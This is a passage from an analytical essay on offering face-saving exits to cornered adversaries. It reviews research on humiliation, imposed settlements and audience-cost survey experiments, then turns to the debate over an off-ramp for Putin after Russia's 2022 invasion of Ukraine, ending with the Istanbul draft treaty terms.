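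They also found that states were more likely to answer restraint with restraint when the stakes were low, meaning that neither grave damage nor the state's survival was in question. This finding is less encouraging for the golden bridge, because a cornered adversary is by definition in a high-stakes crisis.

### What losers do next

A state that yields in one crisis may try to make up for it in the next. In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, Leng (1983) followed six pairs of roughly equal states through three successive crises each. He expected leaders to draw simple lessons from the last crisis, repeating tactics that had worked and blaming failure on having looked too weak. As he expected, states that had done badly bargained more coercively the next time. In *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng, 1988), he used game theory to show why this habit is likely to have consequences neither side wants.

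Leng sampled only pairs of states that had three crises, which excluded any pair whose first settlement ended the quarrel. His study therefore shows how losers behave when a rivalry continues, but not how often losing makes it continue.

Joslyn Barnhart, an American political scientist, has studied losers over longer periods. Her article *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017) argues that a publicly humiliating event makes others doubt a state's image, and so makes the state more likely to reassert its status. Her later book, *The Consequences of Humiliation*, discussed by Rathbun, Larson and colleagues (2022) in *Roundtable XXIII-48*, tests the theory on a standard catalogue of disputes between states. In the ten years after a military defeat, states were 42 per cent more likely to initiate a conflict, anything from a threat to a full-scale war, than states that had not been defeated.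 If, hypothetically, 20 in every 100 undefeated states started a conflict in a decade, about 28 in every 100 defeated states would.

Barnhart found that twenty years after a defeat, great powers were more likely to target states that had no part in it, whereas minor powers were more likely to target the state that had beaten them. Her leading example is France, which lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and annexed Tunis ten years later. Though it harmed Tunis, Bismarck, the German chancellor, encouraged the annexation as a golden bridge for France because he wanted the French to think less about revenge.

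Barnhart also treats the Soviet nuclear build-up of the late 1960s as a reaction to humiliation over Cuba. Moscow had other reasons to want more missiles, but if she is right, the secret removal of the Jupiters did little to reduce the longer-term damage.

Michael Masterson, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that the statistics measure lost wars and lost territory, not humiliation itself, which is assumed to follow from them. But a defeat also changes a country's economy, population, army and politics, and any of these changes could lead to another conflict. Ordinary statistical controls cannot separate their effects from the effect of humiliation, because all these changes result from the defeat.

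### Imposed settlements and longer peace

Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush (2003), in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict*, found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements than after negotiated ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if humiliated states tended to fight again. They reasoned that an imposed settlement leaves only the loser with a reason to challenge it, so the winner has one dissatisfied state to deter. After a compromise, both sides have given something up, and either may try to get it back.

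Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, repeated the test on 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. They used survival analysis to compare how long each type of settlement kept a pair of states from another dispute. Peace again lasted longest after imposed settlements.

They also distinguished a dispute's outcome (who prevailed, if anyone) from its settlement (whether the winner dictated terms, the two sides negotiated them, or they agreed on nothing). Once they controlled for the settlement, the outcome had no significant effect on how long peace lasted.

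This weakens the explanation that imposed settlements last because they follow crushing defeats. If defeat alone kept the peace, a victory should have led to a longer peace whatever the settlement. However, a catalogue of disputes can record a victory when a navy chases off a few fishing boats as well as when an army takes a capital, so a recorded victory is weak evidence of whether the loser could still fight. The data may also omit some of the most crushing defeats. In related research on trade and renewed conflict, Germany and Japan leave the sample after 1945 because, under occupation, they no longer counted as members of the international system.

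### How both findings could be true

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they look for different kinds of trouble.

| Study | Whose behaviour it follows | What counts as trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Huth | An attacker, within one crisis | Force against the threatened state |
| Leng | The same two states, in their next crisis | Harsher bargaining |
| Barnhart | A defeated state, for ten or twenty years | Starting a conflict with anyone |
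| Quackenbush and Venteicher | The same two states, until their next dispute | Any new dispute between them |

When a defeated great power leaves its conqueror alone but attacks a weaker country, Barnhart counts the attack as aggression. Quackenbush and Venteicher's data still show a lasting peace, because the original two states have not fought each other again. An imposed settlement can therefore benefit the winner while harming the loser's neighbours.

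That cannot explain the minor powers, which in Barnhart's study took revenge on the state that had beaten them. Timing may explain some of it, because Barnhart expects badly damaged states to avoid conflict until they recover, and a dictated peace would look solid in the meantime.

The balance of power probably matters more. Leng studied evenly matched states, which still had the means to try harder the next time. A government that can dictate terms is usually stronger than its opponent. If that is the main difference, humiliation is most dangerous when the loser can still fight, and the golden bridge is advice for dealing with an enemy who is trapped but still armed. The finding that crushed enemies stay quiet is consistent with Tu Mu's advice to crush the enemy once he starts running. However, none of these studies tests the explanation directly. A direct test would compare losers who were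 equally weak after the dispute but whom the winners had treated differently.

Negotiated settlements also differ from off-ramps. A winner can dictate the substance and leave the loser a dignified story, and two exhausted governments can negotiate a text that humiliates one of them. Negotiated agreements vary in quality too. Research on ceasefires after wars has found that demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions help peace to last, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was. Such assurances make a promise safer to accept. A study that puts every negotiated text into a single category will group agreements that contain them with hasty ones that neither side expected to keep.

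### Mediators as cover

Third parties helped arrange many negotiated settlements. A mediator can give a leader political cover, as Pakistan's request did for Trump and Araghchi in April 2026. Kyle Beardsley has developed this idea in his work on why governments accept mediation.

Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* examines why mediation tends to reduce fighting in the short run but produces settlements that tend to be more fragile later. A plausible reason is that mediators can provide pressure, money and an excuse to stop fighting, but rarely keep doing so for years. When their attention moves elsewhere, each side is left with terms it might never have accepted without help. Voters who forgave a concession made for the sake of peace may also be less forgiving when peace does not follow.

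But mediators probably see more than their share of bitter disputes, because governments that can settle a quarrel themselves have little need of a mediator. Some of the settlements in those disputes would probably have failed whoever arranged them. Even a short pause may be worth having if the alternative is an immediate attack.

### The crises that never enter the data

The same difficulty affects every attempt to count how often off-ramps succeed, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 80 easy crises, of which 10 per cent end in war, and 20 hard ones, of which 60 per cent would end in war without an off-ramp. Governments offer off-ramps only in the 20 hard crises and cut the risk there to 40 per cent, which prevents four wars. Yet anyone comparing the two groups would find war in 40 per cent of the crises with an off-ramp and 10 per cent of those without, and might conclude that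 off-ramps cause wars.

Researchers could correct for this if they could measure how hard each crisis was, but much of the difficulty depends on what leaders privately think.

The opposite error is to credit an off-ramp with a retreat that would have happened anyway. This can occur when a government waits to offer an exit until it senses that its opponent is looking for one, as Khrushchev probably was by the time Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin.

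Another problem is that historians may record a crisis without its secret off-ramps. Leng's study of successive crises and Huth's article both appeared before Sorensen's admission, when anyone relying on the official American account of the Cuban missile crisis would have recorded no concession over Turkey. Such mistakes make firmness look more effective than it was, because the record includes the public threats but not the secret concession. Nobody knows how many other crises ended with a promise that both sides have kept secret.

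A research grant abstract on Grantome, a database of funded projects, says that earlier studies concentrated on peace agreements reached after wars and deadly conflicts, so they may have missed many that prevented a war. The abstract adds that researchers had recorded whether the two sides negotiated, but not whether they reached a substantive agreement. The grant was for coding the settlements of all disputes in the standard catalogue since 1816, including those that never went beyond threats.

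Data on disputes could not settle the moral hazard argument even if they covered every dispute. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues observe in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* that research on peace talks usually takes the dispute as given and asks how to resolve it. Such research cannot detect whether the prospect of an easy exit encourages leaders to start disputes, or whether a dignified peace discourages them, because either effect would change how many disputes occur.

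Face remains the hardest thing to observe. Huth inferred it from how a defender bargained, and Barnhart from defeats and lost territory. Experimenters can get closer by humiliating some participants and not others. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson 2022) used survey and laboratory experiments to test whether humiliation affected decisions unrelated to its cause. Humiliated participants were more willing to choose conflict, which in a dispute between states would narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. However, the participants did not have to rebuild an army or answer to a cabinet, as a humiliated state's leaders might.

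## Survey experiments on whether publics let leaders back down

In a survey experiment, researchers can describe the same retreat to hundreds of people and change only the explanation for it. Records of past disputes cannot show how a public would have reacted to a different excuse for the same retreat. Some survey experiments test the golden bridge quite directly, because the adversary supplies the explanation.

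### Tomz's invented invasion

Michael Tomz, an American political scientist, established the design that later experiments followed in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). His respondents read that one country has sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the American president says that the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to push the invaders out but sends no troops. The invasion succeeds in both versions, so the two presidents differ only in what they said. Respondents then rate how the president handled the situation, and the gap between the two groups' ratings is the audience cost. Researchers can also add a version in which he carries out the threat.

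Tomz assigned the versions at random, which avoids the problem that leaders who fear punishment rarely make empty threats in real life. Respondents strongly disapproved of the president who made an empty threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that 72 per cent said they disapproved because he had said one thing and done another. The figure falls to 61 per cent when respondents who thought he had misread the situation through incompetence are excluded.

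Trager and Lynn Vavreck report that Tomz also found a larger penalty for backing down once fighting had begun, but not after a mere display of force. This finding only partly supports Fearon's model, in which the penalty grows throughout a public confrontation. It also gives mediators a reason to act quickly, before fighting begins.

If voters mainly dislike inconsistency, a leader needs a reason for changing his mind. Levy and colleagues tested this on 2,226 Americans. Those who read that the president dropped his threat because of new information rewarded him for changing course. The president gave this reason himself, but an adversary can also create new information, for instance by making a new promise after the president issues his threat.

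### When the adversary supplies the reason

In *Untying Hands*, Kai Quek (2021) asked whether one side in a dispute can restore the other's freedom to concede, which he calls "untying hands". He tested three ways of doing it: a counterthreat, a reassurance and an appeal to a norm.

In January 2020 he gave 1,531 Americans a version of Tomz's scenario. They all read that the president threatened to push out the invaders but sent no troops when the invasion continued. A baseline group read nothing else. Each of the other five groups read one extra sentence before learning how the crisis ended.

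In the baseline group, 23 per cent approved of the president's handling of the crisis. Approval rose to 35 per cent when the attacking country threatened to inflict heavy losses on the United States if it intervened. It was 36 per cent when the attacker promised to cooperate with the United States on regional stability after the war, and 41 per cent when it said that the conflict was purely between the two countries and others should stay out.

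The last two groups read messages from someone other than the attacker. One group read that the UN Secretary General said unilateral US intervention would be inappropriate, and the other read that military experts said intervention would be very costly. The table converts the regression estimates in the appendix to *Untying Hands* into odds ratios for all five messages. A ratio of 2 means that the message doubled the odds of a more favourable answer.

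| Extra message | Rating of the president | View of the effect on America's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's counterthreat | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Attacker's reassurance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Attacker's appeal to non-interference | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| UN Secretary General's objection | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Military experts' warning | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The attacker's messages raised approval about as much as those from the United Nations or the United States' own military experts, though Americans might be expected to trust a country that had just invaded its neighbour far less. The attacker's counterthreat and the experts' warning both gave heavy losses from intervention as a reason to back down, and respondents seem to have accepted that reason from either source.

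The evidence that the messages helped is stronger than the evidence for their ranking. With about 255 people in each group, the gap between 35 and 41 per cent could easily be due to chance. The appeal to non-interference also did the least for America's reputation, and its effect there was not statistically significant. Respondents may have felt that the president was right to stay out of the quarrel but that having threatened to join it made the country look worse. Even with the most effective message, fewer than half of respondents approved.

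Quek's experiment had no group in which the president promised from the start to stay out, so it shows that the messages made the retreat more popular, but not that they reduced the penalty for breaking one's word. Telling people that a war would be expensive might make staying out more popular by the same amount, whatever the president had said before. A leader looking for a way out may not care about the difference, since he needs support for the whole decision.

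The example is also uncomfortable for people who recommend golden bridges, because an aggressor can use the same methods to talk a defender out of helping. In this scenario, the president is trying to protect a country under attack. The invader gives him an excuse to abandon it, and keeps everything it has taken.

### China, Japan and Taiwan

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in which Chinese respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan. In the baseline version, China's leaders made concessions. Approval was higher in each of four other versions, in which the leaders accepted United Nations mediation, turned to economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's identity as a peaceful nation, or pointed to the harm a conflict would do to the country's development. Respondents reacted very differently to a threat.

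Approval fell below the baseline when Chinese leaders backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that American pressure meant to force China to retreat could make it even harder for its leaders to do so.

A threat helped an American president who backed down but hurt Chinese leaders who did so, perhaps because respondents were judging different situations. The Americans were judging a promise to rescue a third country, and the threat reminded them of the losses a rescue would bring. The Chinese were judging a territorial dispute with an old enemy that the United States had stepped in to support, and yielding to the United States may itself have been the humiliation. But the two experiments also used different countries, years and wording, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

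Washington still has a fairly clear reason to make its threats to China in private, because the Chinese public cannot resent a threat it never hears about. This adds to Kurizaki's case for private threats. A public appeal by the United Nations, like the one Kennedy had Cordier prepare in 1962, looks safer than a public ultimatum, since UN messages raised approval in both countries.

Quek has also studied whether the Chinese government can calm hostility towards a rival. In *Managing Nationalism* (2024), whose abstract is on the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* page, he and Samuel Chan found that official persuasion made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when it did not change how they felt about that rival. It worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless they could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them. Highly patriotic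 citizens are probably also the most likely to protest against a retreat.

*Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago, 2024) reports a Japanese experiment with scenarios based on the real dispute between Japan and China. The experiment measured support for a leader who backed down, and also the damage to his reputation at home and abroad, which approval ratings leave out. Strategies that reduced the domestic backlash also made the public at home think that the country's reputation had suffered less, but they generally did nothing for its reputation among foreigners.

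A good excuse may therefore only partly save a leader's face. It may be enough if he mainly fears the voters, but he has much less reason to accept it if he fears that a rival will make further demands.

Concessions that betray an ally are harder to excuse. In *Reneging on Alliances* (2023), Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu found that people were more forgiving of a broken alliance commitment when keeping it would have been costly. But sidestepping the commitment did not help the leader, though similar tactics do help one who drops an ordinary threat. This gives some support to Kennedy's fear of openly trading away the missiles in Turkey, although he had to consider allied governments as well as American voters.

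In Taiwan, a 2025 experiment found that backing down drew a backlash whatever the justification. This exception is important because off-ramps are usually recommended for high-stakes disputes. Taiwan's public faces a far stronger power that claims the island, and may see any retreat as the first of several. If so, how its own leaders justified a retreat would matter less than a promise about what comes next. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues found about high-stakes crises.

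### When both sides claim to have won

A leader can also deny having backed down. John Koo and Quek's *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), based on the trade war between the United States and China, examines whether a government that gives way can persuade its public that doing so was a win.

According to the University of Hong Kong summary, some descriptions of China's conduct made Chinese respondents feel that their side was winning, and these reduced the public backlash the Chinese government faced for de-escalating. But when America described its own conduct in the same way, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if America had backed down.

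This matters for anyone who plans to end a crisis by letting both sides declare victory, since each public can also hear what the other side's leader says. A negotiator might do better to give the two governments different things to celebrate, so that their claims don't contradict each other. One could say that it had protected its territory, and the other that it had reopened trade.

The experiment was about tariffs, and people may be stricter about who won when soldiers have died. Rival claims of victory do not always wreck a settlement; the American truce with Iran in April 2026 survived them. A leader who badly wants to end a conflict can tolerate the other side's claim of victory even if his voters dislike it.

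### Why a strong opponent's promise is hard to believe

In Quek's experiment, a one-sentence reassurance from the attacker raised approval by 13 percentage points. The attacker made a promise about regional stability and had not threatened the United States with further demands. It is harder for a target of coercion to judge whether the country threatening it will keep a promise to leave it alone in the future.

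In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in a hypothetical crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. Respondents judged whether China would carry out its threat if the United States refused, whether it would still put pressure on American forces if the United States conceded, and how firmly the United States should resist.

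The researchers randomly varied two facts. The first was whether the United States or China had military superiority in the region. The second concerned an agreement China had made with Vietnam five years earlier to divide another group of islands. China had either kept to that agreement or pressed Vietnam for more.

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It also made the assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points, because a country that would win a war can safely make another demand later. China's good record with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about a third of a point, left belief in the threat unchanged, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. A strong state can therefore build a reputation for restraint without looking weak, at least in this scenario.

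However, superiority also made respondents less willing to resist overall, because the stronger threat outweighed the loss of trust. This is the opposite of the earlier numerical example, in which extra troops damaged the offer more than the gamble. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so added strength had plenty of room to make the threat more frightening. If a target already expects the threat to be carried out, more strength might do little except undermine the assurance.

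They go further in their conclusion and suggest that the United States struggles to coerce other countries because of its overwhelming strength. The experiment does not show this, since the stronger challenger did better. Their historical cases are more suggestive. Before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, repeatedly sought assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, a precedent that any ruler who receives a similar promise now can take into account.

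Political scientists disagree about why a weak target resists a threat it believes. Todd Sechser argues that it fights to build a reputation for toughness, which might discourage further demands. Cebul and colleagues think it resists because it expects more demands whatever it does, so it gains nothing by yielding. An off-ramp that lets the target yield without looking weak could help if Sechser is right. If Cebul and colleagues are right, it would work only if it also changed what the target expected the stronger side to do next.

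Voters might help make a leader's promise to stay out of a conflict believable by punishing him if he breaks it. Levy and colleagues found that a president who made such a promise and then went in lost support, though less than one who made an empty threat. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), Quek found that the president loses support both because the public dislikes the inconsistency and because he forfeits the credit he had earned by promising not to fight. But a later attempt to replicate Levy and colleagues' result did not find the penalty, so a government should be wary of trusting a rival's promise just because it was made in public.

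Foreigners may remember a broken promise better than a country's own voters do. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* describes a survey experiment with American respondents about military build-ups by China and Japan. When a country broke a commitment to peace, respondents were less inclined to believe its later commitments. This is the converse of the finding about China and Vietnam, and supports it. Neither experiment shows how long a good or bad record affects a country's credibility, or whether the record carries over to a new leader.

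### Whether the other side notices the damage

A government will offer its opponent a face-saving way out only if it realises that the opponent needs one. The historical evidence on this is discouraging. Scholars have looked for signs that Khrushchev understood Kennedy's domestic difficulties in 1962 and have found few, although Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin about some of them.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed the public in a threatened country. In October 2025 they showed 1,404 Americans a dispute over a United States military base in a foreign country. In one version, the leader of a neighbouring state threatens to remove the base by force, the United States refuses to leave, and he does nothing. In the other, he never makes the threat. Respondents then estimated whether the leader's own people would approve of how he had handled the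 situation.

Respondents expected the leader's approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The expected fall was similar for a dictator (30.0 points) and an elected leader (27.1 points). Respondents also took the two leaders' threats about equally seriously. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 23.7 points when the dictator made it and 21.8 points when the elected leader did.

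Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively. Their comparison rests on four groups of about 350 people, so it can't rule out a modest difference between the two. The result suggests that people can recognise a foreign dictator's need to save face as readily as an elected leader's. That should make it a little easier for a president to explain to voters why a dictator needs help backing down.

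But the questionnaire asked respondents directly what the other country's people would think. In a real crisis, nobody prompts a cabinet to consider this, and its members have their own public to worry about. Some signals also fail. In laboratory experiments Quek published in 2016, players with strong reasons to stand firm were more likely to spend money to prove it, but their opponents did not give way as the spenders expected.

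### From respondents to rulers

The respondents in all these experiments had nothing to lose. Most read a few sentences about an invented crisis and gave an opinion a minute later, without seeing casualties on the news or hearing an opposition party call the president a coward. In Quek's experiment, nobody contradicts the attacker's reassurance. If a real president repeated it, critics would accuse him within hours of believing an invader. Experiments that include this criticism would better show how much of the 13-point gain survives.

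Heavy use of American respondents adds to the problem. *To war or not to war* (2025), an article about Japan, objects that these respondents may have no direct connection to the disputes they judge. The Chinese and Japanese experiments are valuable partly because they concern a real rivalry. Chinese respondents may be cautious about criticising their government, but the comparisons between excuses still hold as long as respondents are equally cautious in every experimental group.

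Leaders and officials may also think differently from the public. They tend to be more patient and better at anticipating an opponent's moves, which could make them more alert to a false assurance. Some evidence suggests that the gap is not large. Cebul and colleagues got similar results from the respondents who most resembled policymakers, and Takei and colleagues cite research on judgements of resolve in which members of Israel's parliament answered much as the American public had. But experiments on officials are usually small and could easily miss an effect of the size Quek found.

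A larger problem is that these experiments measure approval, which is a poor guide to what a cornered leader fears. A rise in approval from 23 to 36 per cent could decide an election, but it would not have saved Khrushchev from the Presidium or Nawaz Sharif from his generals. Public opinion can still matter to such leaders, since plotters may wait until a leader is unpopular. But a leader who expects prison or a coup after backing down needs to know what a few armed or powerful people will do, and no experiment has asked them.

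## The dispute over an off-ramp for Russia, and what Russia has done since 2022

Vladimir Putin does not face free elections, so he has less reason than most leaders to fear a fall in the polls. But when his invasion of Ukraine began to go wrong in 2022, many Western officials thought that he could lose his office and perhaps his life if Russia were defeated, and that he might do something desperate to avoid defeat. They disagreed about whether to help him find a way out.

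The dispute over an off-ramp began almost as soon as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 the Christian Science Monitor's *Wanted* described Western diplomats looking for an "exit ramp", a formula that would stop the attacks and give Putin political cover for stopping them. It used the term "Putin paradox" for their difficulty, which was that more brutal fighting by Russia made peace more urgent but also made Western publics less willing to accept any settlement that rewarded him. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, wanted to leave room for diplomacy but also wrote that Putin's aggression "must fail and be seen to fail".

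### The case for helping Putin out

People who wanted an off-ramp seldom set out their whole argument, but it needs four claims to work:

1. Putin was cornered, or could become so.
2. A cornered leader with nuclear weapons may escalate.
3. There were terms that he would accept and Ukraine could bear.
4. Offering those terms would do less harm than running the risk.

President Emmanuel Macron of France became the best-known advocate of an off-ramp in early June 2022, when he told French regional newspapers that "we must not humiliate Russia", so that diplomats could build a way out once the fighting stopped. He was talking about the peace after the war, not offering Putin concessions to end it, but few people in Kyiv understood him that way. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied that such calls could only humiliate France.

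Crook (2022) made a fuller version of the argument that September in *An off-ramp for Putin is repugnant but necessary*, two days after Putin called up 300,000 reservists and said his nuclear threat was "not a bluff". Crook accepted that Ukraine was winning and thought this made it a good time for a deal. He wanted a settlement that would let Putin "claim a victory that everybody else understands to be a defeat". For example, he suggested a ceasefire on the existing battle lines, after which Russia would keep some territory and most of Ukraine would join NATO.

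Crook doubted that threats alone would hold Putin back, because sanctions were already severe and the United States had carefully kept its own soldiers out of the war, so it would struggle to convince anyone that it would attack Russia. He also found it inconsistent that analysts on the other side called Putin's invasion reckless but relied on him to be prudent about a nuclear strike.

On 6 October President Biden told guests at a fundraiser that his government was trying to work out "what is Putin's off-ramp?" He also warned that a limited nuclear strike could end in Armageddon. A month later General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, publicly argued for talks, but for a different reason. Hoffman recounts in *‘Let’s Make a Deal’* that Milley thought Ukraine was unlikely to drive the Russians out completely and should bargain while it was strong and they were weak.

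### Four objections

Timothy Snyder, a Yale historian of Eastern Europe, called the search for off-ramps "deeply perverse". He argued that Putin had spent twenty years, without foreign help, inventing "reassuring fictions" for Russians. In Snyder's account, Putin declares victory and changes the subject when something goes badly. If Snyder is right, embarrassment alone cannot corner Putin, and a face-saving story is the one part of an off-ramp he can always supply himself.

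Andreas Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist, reported Snyder's view in the Star Tribune's *Fig leafs and off-ramps* (2022). He also gave the reply that Ukraine had by then routed Russian troops so visibly that propaganda could no longer hide it, and that the pressure on Putin came mainly from hawks who wanted a harsher war. Those hawks may not accept a story that satisfies people who watch the evening news.

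In *The Atlantic* in May 2022, the American historian and journalist Anne Applebaum rejected the assumption that Putin would accept any reasonable terms. She argued that he was not looking for a way out, and that a compromise would give him time to prepare another attack. The political scientist James Goldgeier made a similar point in Munk Debates' *Ukraine War Debate*, nearly a year into the war, saying that Putin had been given plenty of off-ramps and had "shown no interest in taking them". His opponent, Emma Ashford, replied that Putin might deserve a dead end, but it was not clear "that that's better for everybody else". This is a fair point about the danger of leaving Putin no way out, but it doesn't answer Goldgeier, because Putin could still refuse one.

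A better answer to Applebaum is that Putin's interest in an exit depends on how the war is going. He might want in October what he ignored in May, which is a reason to leave the offer open. But an offer can do damage even if nobody takes it, as Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare, explained in *Macron Must Avoid the Immolation of French Influence*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He complained that Macron was making concessions before talks had begun and getting nothing in return. Because only Putin can say what humiliates him, once the West has promised not to do so, he can reject any proposal, or demand a better one, by calling it humiliating.

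Watling called it sensible to explore privately what Moscow might accept. He objected to Macron doing so in public because it suggested to Putin that Ukraine's supporters would eventually tire, which gave him a reason to keep fighting. Macron later took a much harder position, and by February 2024 he was refusing to rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine.

The remaining objection is that other people would bear the losses. Kennedy could trade away American missiles in 1962, but the land Putin wanted in 2022 was, as Kluth put it, not Biden's to trade. Kluth found very little else that the West could offer. A promise to pull NATO back would frighten Poland and the Baltic states, and lifting sanctions would not impress Putin's supporters. A neutral Ukraine would need so many weapons to defend itself that Russians would never believe it was neutral.

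Crook replied that Ukraine's interests only partly overlapped with the West's. Ukraine had the most to lose from a bad peace, but a nuclear war would hurt everyone, so other governments were entitled to a say. That justifies them in deciding how much to risk on Ukraine's behalf, though not obviously in giving away Ukrainian towns.

Whether an off-ramp is worth offering also depends on how much it would change the chance of a nuclear strike, now and later, as well as on how terrible a nuclear war would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a strike would be 100 times as bad as the concessions needed to avoid one. An offer that lowers the chance of a strike from 5 per cent to 3 is worth making, because the benefit (0.02 × 100 = 2) is twice the harm done by the concessions. An offer that lowers it only to 4.5 per cent is not. If rewarding this threat adds more than one percentage point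 to the chance of a later strike, by Russia or anyone else, even the better offer does more harm than good. Kluth thought that dictators elsewhere would learn from Putin's success. Crook thought the war had exposed Russia's weakness so thoroughly that fears of Putin pausing and then coming back for more were "a stretch".

### Retreats from Kyiv and Kherson

Russia's retreats are the best test of Snyder's claim. At the end of March 2022, as Russia's attempt to encircle Kyiv was failing, its defence ministry announced that it would sharply reduce operations around the capital to build trust for peace talks. Russian troops left northern Ukraine within about a week, and the withdrawal did Putin no visible political harm. Many of the troops went to fight in the Donbas, the eastern area made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions.

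The retreat from Kherson was much harder to explain away. It was the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion, and on 30 September Putin had declared that its people would be Russian citizens forever. On 9 November his defence minister appeared on television and ordered the army out of the city, after the commander in Ukraine recommended withdrawing to save soldiers' lives. Putin did not take part. His spokesman said Kherson was still part of Russia.

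Putin abandoned a city he had annexed six weeks earlier, let his generals announce it and stayed in power. Snyder's argument looks strong here. But both retreats let the war continue, so the hawks could see them as temporary setbacks. Ending the war would leave them no later victory to hope for, and Putin has not yet tried to explain such an outcome.

Putin also accepted a small off-ramp from another government that autumn. On 29 October Russia suspended its participation in an agreement that let ships carry Ukrainian grain across the Black Sea. Turkey, Ukraine and the United Nations kept the ships moving, which left Putin to choose between attacking cargo vessels and being ignored. Four days later Russia rejoined, saying Ukraine had given written guarantees not to use the shipping corridor for attacks. Ukraine said it had promised nothing new. The episode is close to a textbook golden bridge,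 because Turkey acted as go-between and Russia got a public reason to return that required no concession from Ukraine. However, the stakes were low, and Russia left the agreement the following July.

The hawks proved to be a real danger in June 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner mercenaries had done some of the heaviest fighting, accused the generals of incompetence and sent an armed column towards Moscow. This time Putin offered the off-ramp, under which Prigozhin would move to Belarus and prosecutors would drop the charges. Two months later Prigozhin died in a plane crash, which many Western officials believed was no accident, though the Kremlin denied involvement. The episode may give other governments reason to doubt Putin's promises. It may also have reminded Putin that a promise of safety offers little protection to someone who has given up his army.

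### Annexation and the nuclear alarm

Putin himself made it much harder to back down. In September 2022, after Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region, he ordered a mobilisation and then annexed four regions, Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, though his army did not fully control them. Since 2020 Russia's constitution has forbidden giving away Russian territory. Any ceasefire that left Russian forces short of the four regions' borders would therefore require Putin to tolerate Ukrainian rule over places that are Russian under Russian law.

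Kluth compared this to a commander burning his ships, and advocates of an off-ramp took it as a sign of desperation. But a leader can gain by looking unable to retreat, as Schelling's anarchist did by carrying explosives around London. Outsiders could not tell how much of Putin's predicament was real.

Putin had promised to defend Russia's territorial integrity with every means available, and the annexations extended that promise to land that Ukraine was retaking. American officials warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if it used nuclear weapons. In late October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned his Western counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", and they feared the claim was a pretext for escalation. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn. Bob Woodward reported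 in his book *War* (2024) that American intelligence had put the chance at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian force at Kherson.

Ukraine never surrounded the Russian force at Kherson. The force had the Dnipro river behind it and the bridges were damaged, but Moscow said it got more than 30,000 soldiers across by 11 November 2022. The Russians had a physical outlet of the kind Sun Tzŭ recommended. No public evidence shows that Ukraine left it open on purpose, and Ukrainian rockets had been hitting the crossings for months.

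Nobody outside the Kremlin knows why Putin held back. He may never have meant to use a nuclear weapon, and on 27 October he said publicly that using one would make no political or military sense. He may have feared the American response, or losing the support of China, whose leader spoke out against nuclear threats in early November. A third possible explanation, and the only one of these that supports the golden bridge, is that he held back because his soldiers escaped and he never had to face the disaster that worried American intelligence.

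Putin has had other humiliations since. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and he drove them out with conventional forces. The public is not urging him to use nuclear weapons either. The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, reported in *Конфликт с Украиной в июне 2026 года* (2026) that six in ten Russians thought nothing in the present conflict could justify their use, while three in ten disagreed.

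Setbacks led Putin to escalate: he mobilised, annexed land and started bombing Ukraine's power stations. Predictions that he would use nuclear weapons have so far been wrong. But none of his defeats plainly threatened to remove him from power, so his behaviour is weak evidence about what he would do if one did.

### The Istanbul drafts

The terms that both sides might most plausibly have accepted date from the first weeks of the war. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators produced an outline in Istanbul on 29 March 2022 and exchanged drafts of a treaty until mid-April. Ukraine would have become permanently neutral, with no nuclear weapons or foreign bases, but could still have joined the European Union. A group of guarantor states, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia itself, would have promised to help defend Ukraine. The outline put off the question of Crimea for up to fifteen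 years and left the Donbas for Putin and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to discuss in person.

The drafts, which the *New York Times* published in 2024, show large gaps between the two sides. Russia wanted to limit Ukraine's army to 85,000 soldiers, while Ukraine proposed 250,000. Russia also wanted the guarantors to act only if they all agreed, which would have allowed Russia, as a guarantor, to veto the defence of Ukraine against a Russian attack.

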